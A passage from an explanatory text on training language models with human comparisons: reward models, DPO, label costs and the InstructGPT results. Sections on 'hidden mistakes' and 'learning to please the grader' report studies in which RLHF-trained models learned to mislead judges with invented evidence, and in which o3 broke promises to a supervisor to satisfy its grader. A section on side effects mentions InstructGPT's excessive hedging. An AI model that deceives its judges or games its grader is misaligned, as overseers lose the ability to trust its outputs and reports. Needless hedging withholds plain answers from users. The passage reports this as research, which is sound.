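*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to language models, using up to 60,000 labels to train them to write summaries. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) report in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that these models mostly copied sentences from the source. The labellers liked the summaries, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor.

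Stiennon and colleagues therefore supervised their labellers much more closely, with paid training, a shared chat room and regular feedback. Before comparing two summaries of a Reddit post, labellers wrote down what they understood from each one without seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities. The researchers collected 64,832 comparisons. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on these comparisons wrote summaries that labellers preferred to the original posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%.

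The preference-trained models wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's advantage over SFT. After an adjustment for length, labellers still preferred its summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time.

The study shows that training on comparisons can make a model write better summaries than the people it first imitated, but not that comparing is a better use of a labeller's time than writing. The SFT models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for their own purposes, while the comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work. In a fair test, labellers would have spent the same hours writing excellent summaries, which the researchers considered too expensive.

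### Turning choices into scores

A reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model. The developer replaces its last layer, which gives probabilities for the next token, with one that gives a single number, the reward r. The reward model then learns to predict labellers' choices with this formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

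The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's actual choice, just as in next-token training:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

| Reward of a minus reward of b | Predicted preference for a | Loss if the labeller picks a | Loss if the labeller picks b |
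|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Chess ratings work the same way, as Christiano and colleagues point out. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one will beat the other, and a reward gap of 1 equals about 174 Elo points. Because the predictions depend only on the gap, adding 10 to every reward changes none of them, so developers can choose where zero is. Stiennon and colleagues set zero at the average reward of the human summaries.

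The formula leaves out careless mistakes, which people make even when one option is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for these by assuming that 10% of choices were random. With this change, the predicted preference never exceeds 95%, however large the gap.

The formula also assumes that preferences form a consistent order, but a group's preferences may not. Suppose one labeller ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two labellers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce these majorities, and the best fit gives all three answers the same reward. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) warns that circular preferences like these often arise when raters have diverse views.

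*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tests a more flexible formula on more than 177,000 of the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released. The formula multiplies the reward gap by one factor for the individual labeller and another for how closely related the two summaries' sources are, then adds a constant for the summary the labeller saw first.

Reward models improve slowly as they are trained on more comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons and found that each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. Doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8 points. The model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained on all the data, came close to the accuracy of a single person.

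### Raising the reward without drifting

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training program makes answers with high scores more probable. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each score:

R = r − β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

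Here π is the probability the model now gives to answer y, and π₀ is the probability the SFT model gave it. The researchers set β at 0.05, so if training has made an answer 1,000 times as probable, the penalty is 0.05 × ln 1,000, or about 0.35.

The best possible model under this rule has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × e^(r/β)

The table applies it to three possible answers to the moon-landing request, with invented probabilities and rewards.

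| Answer | Reward | Probability at the start | With β = 0.5 | With β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another request | −1 | 60% | 7.2% | 0.2% |
| A correct but dull explanation | 0 | 30% | 26.8% | 5.2% |
| A clear explanation for a child | 1 | 10% | 66.0% | 94.6% |

A lower β lets the model move further from its starting point, but an answer that had zero probability at the start still has zero probability, whatever its reward.

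The penalty is necessary because the reward model only approximates the labellers' judgements. Stiennon and colleagues trained models with progressively weaker penalties and had people compare the results with the human-written summaries. As the penalty weakened, the summaries improved at first, but then people liked them less even though the reward model predicted that they would like them more.

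Collecting new comparisons throughout training helps prevent this, because a reward model that has seen only early attempts may misjudge what the network does later. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, one network learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

### Training without a reward model

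Reinforcement learning is complicated and can be unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a language model on comparisons without it. They rearranged the formula for the best possible model to express the reward in terms of that model's probabilities:

r(x, y) = β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

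The last term is very hard to calculate, because it involves every possible answer. But both answers in a comparison have the same prompt, so it cancels out when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the result into the preference formula gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))])

At the start of training, π equals π₀, so the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and both answers have 100 tokens. If training makes each token of the chosen answer about 5% more probable and each token of the rejected answer about 5% less probable, the two logarithms are roughly 5 and −5. The reward gap is then 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the predicted preference is 73% and the loss falls to 0.31.

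Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The change is larger when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that models could degenerate without this weighting. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can fall even if the chosen answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's logarithm falls more.

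DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning at summarization, dialogue and controlling the sentiment of a text, in models with up to 6 billion parameters. It takes less computing and engineering work, but it uses the same comparisons, so it doesn't by itself reduce the cost of labels.

### How much information a label contains

A choice between two answers contains at most 1 bit of information, the amount in one fair coin toss. Ranking more answers at once yields more, but the pairs overlap: if A is better than B and B is better than C, the order of A and C is already settled. The most a ranking of K answers can contain is log₂ of the number of possible orders, K!:

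| Answers ranked | Pairs | Possible orders | Maximum information | Maximum per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 4.6 bits | 0.76 bits |
| 9 | 36 | 362,880 | 18.5 bits | 0.51 bits |

InstructGPT's labellers ranked between 4 and 9 answers at a time, and each ranking was broken into pairs of answers. An earlier version of Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), explains that the reward model overfits if the training program shuffles these pairs as though they were unrelated. The usual solution is to keep all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step and average their losses.

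Disagreement between people reduces the information further. In one check of the summary project's labels, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. If every label had the same 23% chance of differing, each would give only about 0.22 bits of information about the researchers' preference.

The same calculation can help decide whether to collect several labels per pair or to label more pairs. Stiennon and colleagues found that a majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The vote contains about 0.22 bits, while three single labels on different pairs contain about 0.43 bits in total. The project usually collected one label per pair so that it could cover more pairs, which was the better choice on this calculation.

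A written answer contains far more information. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* implies roughly 3 bits per token of training text, so a 300-token answer would contain about 900 bits. The six tokens "Three astronauts flew to the Moon" contain 10.9 bits under the invented probabilities used earlier.

Most of those bits concern wording. The labeller could have begun with "Long ago" or "Some brave people" instead, but the model has to learn whichever words the labeller chose. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) makes this point about mathematics problems. In SFT, a model must absorb many bits, but only a fraction of them help it solve the problem. A right-or-wrong reward contains at most 1 bit per attempt, but that bit records whether the attempt succeeded. The same applies to comparisons to the extent that labellers choose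 for good reasons.

Even when the training signal is relevant, there is still less of it. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that in reinforcement learning, a model often gets a single score for an attempt that may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

### Why checking can be easier to learn than writing

Stiennon and colleagues point out that SFT rewards a model for matching bad demonstrations as well as good ones. Comparisons can instead teach it to favour the best answers over typical ones.

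DPO learns from the same comparisons without a reward model. Swamy and colleagues asked why training with a reward model so often works better. The reward model is learned entirely from the comparisons, so it can lose information but not add any. The answers that the language model writes during training don't contain new human judgements either. Swamy and colleagues proved that both methods lead to the same result under ideal conditions, provided that the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of preferences.

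In practice, the two methods gave different results when tested on the Reddit summaries with a family of small models called Pythia. One version was trained directly on the human comparisons with DPO. For the other, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked 25 new summaries of each post, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second method's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher. Nearly tripling the number of posts used for new summaries made little difference, so the advantage did not simply come from having more examples.

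Their explanation is that checking is often simpler than writing, just as checking a completed sudoku takes less time than solving one. If a good summary follows fairly simple rules, a network may learn those rules from fewer comparisons than it would need to learn to write good summaries directly. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only the summary-writing models that a simple checker would rate highly. In support of this, reward models much smaller than the language model were about as good at picking out good summaries as reward models of its size.

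Swamy and colleagues tested the idea by removing the difference between checking and writing:

- **Two-word summaries.** Writing two words is about as simple as judging them. The reward model improved the win rate by only about 1 point.
- **Overlap with a reference.** They scored each summary by how many words it shared, in order, with one particular human summary. Checking this requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it. The reward model gave no improvement.

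Both results fit the explanation, and the other explanations Swamy and colleagues considered fit the experiments less well. But the evidence comes mainly from one task, and GPT-4o often replaced human judges. The experiments also test only two ways of using comparisons, so they don't show whether comparisons work better than demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues expect a similar argument to apply to SFT, and they cite studies in which learning a checker from demonstrations worked better than imitating the demonstrations.

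### When judges disagree

One objection to this approach is that people often disagree about which answer is better. On the summaries, researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, and labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. Agreement among researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest pairs to 80% on the easiest.

Some of this disagreement does little harm. The preference formula allows for people disagreeing about answers of similar quality, and random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of labels. Discussion also helps, since the researchers agreed on about 95% of the pairs they had talked over. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the less reliable labellers, the reward model didn't improve.

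Disagreement about what matters is harder to average away. Labellers compared two summaries of a Reddit post by someone anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Four chose the summary that covered more of the post but was partly wrong, and three chose the one that was accurate but missed the main point. A reward model can learn that the first summary is slightly better, but its single score can't represent the two standards the labellers used.

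### Length, confidence and hidden mistakes

Judges also favour qualities that have little to do with whether an answer is right. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that longer answers are chosen disproportionately often in preference datasets, and that people reward answers that agree with them. Reward models can exaggerate these tendencies. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the summary study's 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

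*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that a preference for longer answers isn't always a mistake, because people may really want more detail, and detail takes space. Attempts to remove this preference can go too far. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two corrections that made reward models less sensitive to length but also less accurate overall, and warns that correcting one bias can make a model exploit another. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared short and padded versions of answers to school mathematics problems. An older reward model gave the padded versions higher scores, while some of the newest gave them lower scores.

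Mistakes that judges fail to notice are a more serious problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two models with about 7 billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. People then judged whether the outputs were correct, with 3 minutes for each question and 10 for each program. For the questions, there were two reward models, one trained on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users choose between two models' answers, and the other on judgements of similar answers. The programming reward came from two simple tests, chosen to resemble those people had written to check programs.

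| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Judges' error rate before | Judges' error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The outputs were hardly more correct after training, but people approved of them more often. With the Arena reward, judges accepted 70.2% of wrong answers, up from 46.7%. The model had learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. The programming model wrote faulty programs that passed the judges' own tests and were harder to read.

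These judges had a difficult job because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. With only two possible answers, an error rate above 40% is not much better than guessing. More time or help from software should make judges more accurate, but more careful judgements cost more, which reduces the saving over written answers.

### Learning to please the grader

A model that gets high scores may be doing what its developers want, or it may have learned to do whatever the grader rewards. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training.

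They fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described an automatic grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who value honesty, while the other's described the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often they broke it.

| Version of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
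|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

By late in training, the difference had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly followed the grader rather than users, leaders or the law. When the documents set two of these against each other, without the grader, its behaviour changed comparatively little.

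To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to please graders, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. A further version, after training that rewarded cheating on tests, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

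The study is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to aim for what its grader rewards, but the grader was a program that marked code. A reward model trained on comparisons is also a grader, so the same could happen with human preferences. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chat model trained on human feedback may be most aware of what earns a reward when it is in a conversation, but they tested only coding.

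## Prompting, written answers and comparisons tested against each other

A developer can improve a base model's answers with a better prompt, with demonstrations or with comparisons. OpenAI's InstructGPT experiment tested all three on GPT-3 and had people judge the results. Later studies examined how to divide a budget between demonstrations and comparisons, and what happens when the labels contain many mistakes.

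### The labels behind InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance site, and the data company Scale AI. They tested applicants on flagging sensitive text, ranking answers and replying to delicate requests. They mostly chose people who agreed with them at least 75% of the time and scored 6 out of 7 for their writing.

Customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT supplied most of the prompts. Before those versions existed, few people sent GPT-3 plain instructions, so labellers had to write the first prompts.

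| Stage | Training prompts | Written by labellers | Sent by customers | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

InstructGPT's written answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for labellers' own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts, while the answers that LIMA's researchers wrote averaged 334. All of InstructGPT's demonstrations, including some held back for testing, came to about 620,000 tokens, or as much text as 1,900 answers of LIMA's average length. Some demonstrations also overlapped, because a labeller would write one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers turned it into several training items by putting different examples in the prompt.

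The 33,207 rankings produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus any ties. Before ranking a set of answers, labellers scored each one from 1 to 7 and answered a series of yes-or-no questions about it. OpenAI didn't publish timings, but ranking nine answers this way may well have taken longer than writing one 38-token answer.

### Which answers people preferred

Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best few-shot prompt for GPT-3, and they used the reward model to choose among the candidates. They also used it to decide which version of the SFT model to keep. Both of InstructGPT's main baselines therefore benefited a little from the comparison labels.

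Labellers then judged answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They liked InstructGPT most, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt and plain GPT-3. The table shows how often they preferred the largest, 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to other models of the same size.

| InstructGPT compared with | Labellers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
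| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after SFT | 73% |
| GPT-3 trained on the FLAN dataset | 78% |
| GPT-3 trained on the T0 dataset | 79% |

InstructGPT beat the SFT model by about as much as it beat prompted GPT-3, although the SFT model ranked higher than prompted GPT-3 overall. The margins of error are 2 to 4 points, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much fine-tuning on demonstrations improved on a good prompt, though the gain from training on comparisons is clearer.

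Labellers even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, because the small model did what they asked and GPT-3 often didn't. This preference doesn't show that the small model was more capable, since it scored 55% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, while the large GPT-3 scored 78%.

The main result held up in two checks. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had. The results were also similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, which should have given it an advantage.

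But this comparison does not show which kind of label gives better value, because InstructGPT learned from both the demonstrations and the rankings, while the SFT model had only the demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues did not try using the ranking hours to collect more or longer written answers. Preference-based training also took about 12 times as much computing as SFT.

### Which stage reduced false statements

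For tasks that supply a text to rely on, such as writing a summary, Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT invented content in 21% of its answers and GPT-3 in 41%. It would be natural to credit the comparisons for this improvement. However, the announcement by OpenAI also gives figures for the SFT model, averaged over the three model sizes:

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
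| Answers with invented content | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Answers suitable for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |

OpenAI didn't explain why InstructGPT's rate of invented content is 17% here and 21% in the paper. By either figure, the SFT model invented content least often, and preference-based training at least doubled its rate.

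There are two possible reasons, though nobody tested either. The first is that a model trained on very short answers makes fewer statements, so it has fewer chances to invent something. On another test, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the SFT model's replies were very short or degenerate, because it was the least toxic model and also the one people liked least. The instructions to labellers may also have contributed. While collecting training data, the researchers told labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness, and they reversed this order only for the final evaluation. A reward model trained on those choices might reward extra detail even when the source text doesn't contain it.

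TruthfulQA gives the opposite result. When the prompt contained six sample questions with answers, 25% of the largest GPT-3 model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 27% for SFT and 69% for InstructGPT. SFT's answers were true more often than GPT-3's (52% against 28%), but many of them contained little information. Nearly all the improvement came from the comparisons, though its size depended on the prompt. When the prompt also included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless the model was certain, only 32% of InstructGPT's answers were true and informative, and another 30% were true but uninformative.

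TruthfulQA's questions are about popular myths, which a labeller can often recognise, while the other test measures whether a model sticks to the text it is given. Improvement on one is therefore weak evidence of improvement on the other. Lin, Gao and colleagues found that both SFT and reinforcement learning can lead models to make more false statements.

### Side effects of the comparisons

Training on the comparisons also had some bad effects on InstructGPT, including excessive hedging. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it wrote that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims.

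Reinforcement learning also made GPT-3 worse at some standard tasks, which the researchers call an alignment tax. They reduced the effect by mixing some of the original next-token training into the reinforcement learning, and called the resulting model InstructGPT. The table shows how the largest models scored with no examples in the prompt.

| Task | GPT-3 | SFT | Reinforcement learning alone | InstructGPT |
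|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Questions that need arithmetic or sorting (DROP) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Mixing the original training into fine-tuning made little difference to how much people liked the answers. Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting model instead, even to 100 times its usual strength, did not fully restore the scores.

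### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

The reused datasets in FLAN and T0 were a cheap alternative to new labels. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. The resulting models performed about as well as GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt and worse than the SFT model, which was trained on only 13,000 examples. This is likely because the datasets consist largely of classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of customers' prompts, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The new labels were worth paying for here because they matched what customers wanted.

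InstructGPT's labellers agreed about 73% of the time. The researchers tested whether the labellers shared the same tastes by dividing them into five groups and training reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on, so they had learned more than the habits of particular labellers.

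Still, these labellers were a small and unusual group. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American. They followed OpenAI's written instructions and judged prompts from OpenAI's customers, many of whom came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI's own employees. About 96% of the data was in English. OpenAI acknowledges that an average preference can be the wrong target, for instance when a text affects a minority group whose members would judge it differently. Several labels per comparison would help reveal such disagreements, but OpenAI paid for only one for most comparisons.

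### Dividing a fixed budget

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) tested how best to divide a fixed number of labels between demonstrations and comparisons. They ran more than 1,000 rounds of fine-tuning on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The total ranged from 100 to 20,000 labels, of which demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none. The models learned from the demonstrations first and then from the comparisons, usually through DPO.

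The researchers didn't hire labellers. They mostly used existing data to stand in for new labels:

| Task | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | The posters' own summaries | Human choices collected by Stiennon and colleagues |
| Giving helpful answers | The highest-rated of several existing answers | The highest-rated answer against the lowest-rated |
| Following precise instructions | A public dataset, Tülu 3 | Tülu 3 |
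| School mathematics | GPT-4o's solutions, if the final answer was right | Another model's solutions, scored by GPT-4o |

With fewer than 1,000 labels, using only demonstrations worked best. With more labels, the best results usually came from devoting a larger share to comparisons. On summaries, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 labels split into 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons did about as well as 20,000 labels split into 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons.

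This is good evidence that demonstrations have diminishing returns and that comparisons can then replace them. It is weaker evidence about carefully written demonstrations. The Reddit summaries, for example, were the kind that Stiennon and colleagues' preference-trained models had already beaten. GPT-4o judged the results on summaries and helpfulness, and its choices may differ from people's. On mathematics, the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

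### Why some demonstrations remained necessary

Spending nothing on demonstrations usually worked badly. One of the test problems concerns a woman choosing between a pair of boots and two pairs of heels. One pair of heels costs $33, the other costs twice as much, and together they cost $5 less than the boots. The boots therefore cost 33 + 66 + 5 = $104. Raghavendra and colleagues published the replies of four versions of Llama 3.1 8B:

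| Training | Reply |
|---|---|
| None | $200, with no working |
| 1,000 demonstrations | Clear steps, but subtracts the $5 and gets $94 |
| 10,000 comparisons | Numbered steps that go wrong and then repeat the same line |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 comparisons | Clear steps and the right answer, $104 |

The researchers chose this problem as an illustration, but the overall results follow a similar pattern. Starting by spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations improved mathematics results by 15–20%. On summaries and precise instructions, the larger models eventually improved with comparisons alone, but needed many of them.

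Raghavendra and colleagues blame the penalty in DPO that keeps a model close to its starting point. The base model often answered without any working, so the penalty discouraged the step-by-step style that the comparisons favoured. Weakening the penalty helped slightly. Another likely cause is that the answers in the comparisons came from a Llama model that had already learned from 1,000 demonstrations, rather than from the base model. The base model was therefore learning to choose between two kinds of answer that it rarely produced. Collecting the comparisons also required some demonstrations first.

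### What a comparison costs

In these main experiments, Raghavendra and colleagues assumed that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same, and they found that comparisons were still the better purchase for larger budgets. On two tasks, they then varied the price of a demonstration from a fifth to ten times that of a comparison. Demonstrations were the better choice only when the budget was small or they were much cheaper than comparisons.

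They cite prices for human labels of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. These figures put the ratio of demonstration price to comparison price between 0.75 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, though they describe it as between 1 to 1 and 2 to 1. At $0.50, a demonstration is cheaper than a comparison.

These prices come from different projects, so they are a poor basis for concluding which label is cheaper. Kiela and colleagues gave the price of a written example in 2021, in a paper about building benchmarks. Lee and colleagues reported the price of a comparison in 2024, after buying judgements through Google Cloud. At $24 an hour, $0.50 to $1.00 pays for 75 to 150 seconds of writing. That might be enough for a sentence or two, but not for an answer that needs research.

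It is better to compare the two kinds of label within one project. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) collected both for the same general instructions and told workers how long to spend on each.

| Basis for the estimate | One demonstration | One comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, average time | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.5 |
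| Ye and colleagues, time allowed | 1–2 minutes | 30–60 seconds | About 2 |
| Prices from separate human projects | $0.50–$1.00 | $0.67 | 0.75–1.5 |
| GPT-4o labels for school mathematics | $0.0023 | $0.0011 | 2.1 |

The second row gives the times workers were told to spend, which they may not have kept to. Even so, the two projects that used the same task for both kinds of label suggest that a comparison takes between half and two thirds as long as a demonstration. The difference should be larger when a good answer is long and hard to write but easy to judge, and smaller when the labeller has to check every claim.

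Human labels cost far more than computing in a study of this size. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a graphics processor that rented for $1.75 an hour. At $0.67 each, 10,000 comparisons would have cost $6,700.

### When the labels are unreliable

Most of the evidence for comparisons comes from tasks that labellers can judge fairly well. Ye and colleagues examined what happens when they can't. In most of their experiments, a small language model stood in for the labellers. It wrote the demonstrations and chose between answers, and a larger model learned from these labels. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries, and following instructions while refusing unsafe ones. A small model makes many mistakes on these tasks, but the researchers could measure the results against correct or high-quality answers.

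After SFT, the larger model still did better than the small model whose answers it had copied, though not nearly as well as it did after training on good answers. DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the model worse.

The comparisons were the main cause. When the researchers replaced them with choices that were always correct, DPO improved the model even though it had been trained on unreliable demonstrations. The strength of the penalty for moving away from the SFT model also mattered. With correct comparisons, a weak penalty gave the best results because the model could move far enough to unlearn the errors from its demonstrations. When the comparisons were unreliable, a weak penalty let the model learn the judge's mistakes, and a strong one kept it too close to the faulty SFT model to improve much.

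Ye and colleagues propose using the comparisons to repair the demonstrations instead. Each round of their method, iterative label refinement, has four steps:

1. Divide the demonstrations into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it didn't train on.
3. Ask the labeller to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration, and replace the demonstration if the new answer wins. In most of the experiments, no more than 15% could change in one round.
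4. Train a fresh copy of the base model on the revised demonstrations.

Each round starts from the base model, so the model doesn't carry over errors from earlier rounds. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics when a model with 2 billion parameters supplied the labels for one with 7 billion. The middle row shows the most successful of three versions of DPO designed to tolerate wrong labels.

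| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO adapted for wrong labels | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

The differences are small, but refinement also beat DPO in the other three settings. Refinement still depends on comparisons, since performance fell on every task when new answers replaced old ones without being compared. The results therefore count against one way of using unreliable comparisons, but not against collecting them.

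Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with people, who worked under the time limits in the cost table. The workers' answers were often brief and sometimes wrong. One explained a "random forest", a machine learning method, as a forest that doesn't appear on maps, and another worker later replaced this with the model's correct explanation. This time, DPO helped at first but its gains levelled off, while refinement improved the model in both rounds.

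The pattern resembled the simulations with unreliable demonstrations and reliable comparisons. This suggests that people in a hurry can judge answers reasonably well even when they write poor ones, which supports the original case for comparisons. But answering a general question under time pressure is different from answering one the labeller doesn't understand, and the small models may be closer to the second situation.

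### Why the three studies differ

The results seem to conflict. Comparisons improved InstructGPT greatly, helped in the budget study only after some demonstrations, and did nothing useful in the simulations with unreliable labels. A simple calculation can account for most of this. Suppose each of the model's answers is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the labeller picks the right answer with probability q when only one of the two is right. The number of correct choices minus mistaken ones, per comparison, is then:

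2p(1 − p) × (2q − 1)

The first part is the chance that exactly one answer is right, so that the labeller has a right answer and a wrong one to choose between. The second part is the labeller's accuracy, rescaled so that random guessing scores zero.

| Situation | p | q | Net correct choices per 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, careful labeller | 1% | 90% | 1.6 |
| Model after SFT, careful labeller | 40% | 90% | 38 |
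| Model after SFT, confused labeller | 40% | 55% | 4.8 |

These numbers are invented, but the rows correspond roughly to a base model trained only on comparisons, to InstructGPT and to the simulations by Ye and colleagues. A demonstration doesn't depend on p, because the labeller writes the right answer whether or not the model could have. This would explain why demonstrations are better value at first and comparisons become worth paying for later.

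The calculation treats a labeller's mistakes as random, and enough comparisons would outweigh random mistakes even with q at 55%. But the small models made systematic mistakes, repeatedly misjudging the same kinds of answer, so more of their labels would only reinforce those mistakes in the larger model. That may be why the versions of DPO designed for random errors helped so little.

The studies also measured success differently, with Ouyang and colleagues mainly asking which answer people preferred and Ye and colleagues mostly counting correct answers. Wen and colleagues found that training can raise approval without making answers more correct, and InstructGPT invented more content after SFT even as people liked its answers more. If Ye and colleagues had asked their unreliable judges which model they preferred, DPO might have looked more successful.

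OpenAI also used a different training method, a reward model with reinforcement learning, whereas the two later studies relied mainly on DPO. Swamy and colleagues found that using a reward model can produce better results from the same comparisons, so the later studies may underestimate how much comparisons can improve a model.

In a direct test, the same labellers would be paid for the same number of hours to write answers in one condition and to compare the model's own answers in the other, and careful experts would then judge the results. None of the three studies ran such a test. Ye and colleagues had most of what it needs. Under their time limits, two rounds of 1,000 comparisons took about as long as the 1,000 original demonstrations, so the workers could have written another 1,000 answers instead.

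## What has replaced human labels and what people still do

Since InstructGPT, developers have found four ways to train a model without paying a person to write or judge every answer.

| Substitute | What goes in | What comes out | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written demonstrations | Requests and a capable model | Answers to imitate | Supply the first requests and set rules for filtering |
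| AI feedback | Two answers and written principles | A choice between them | Write the principles and check the judge |
| Verifiable rewards | A problem, an answer and a test | Right or wrong | Write the problems and tests |
| Rubrics | A request, an answer and a list of criteria | A score | Write the requests and criteria |

### Demonstrations written by models

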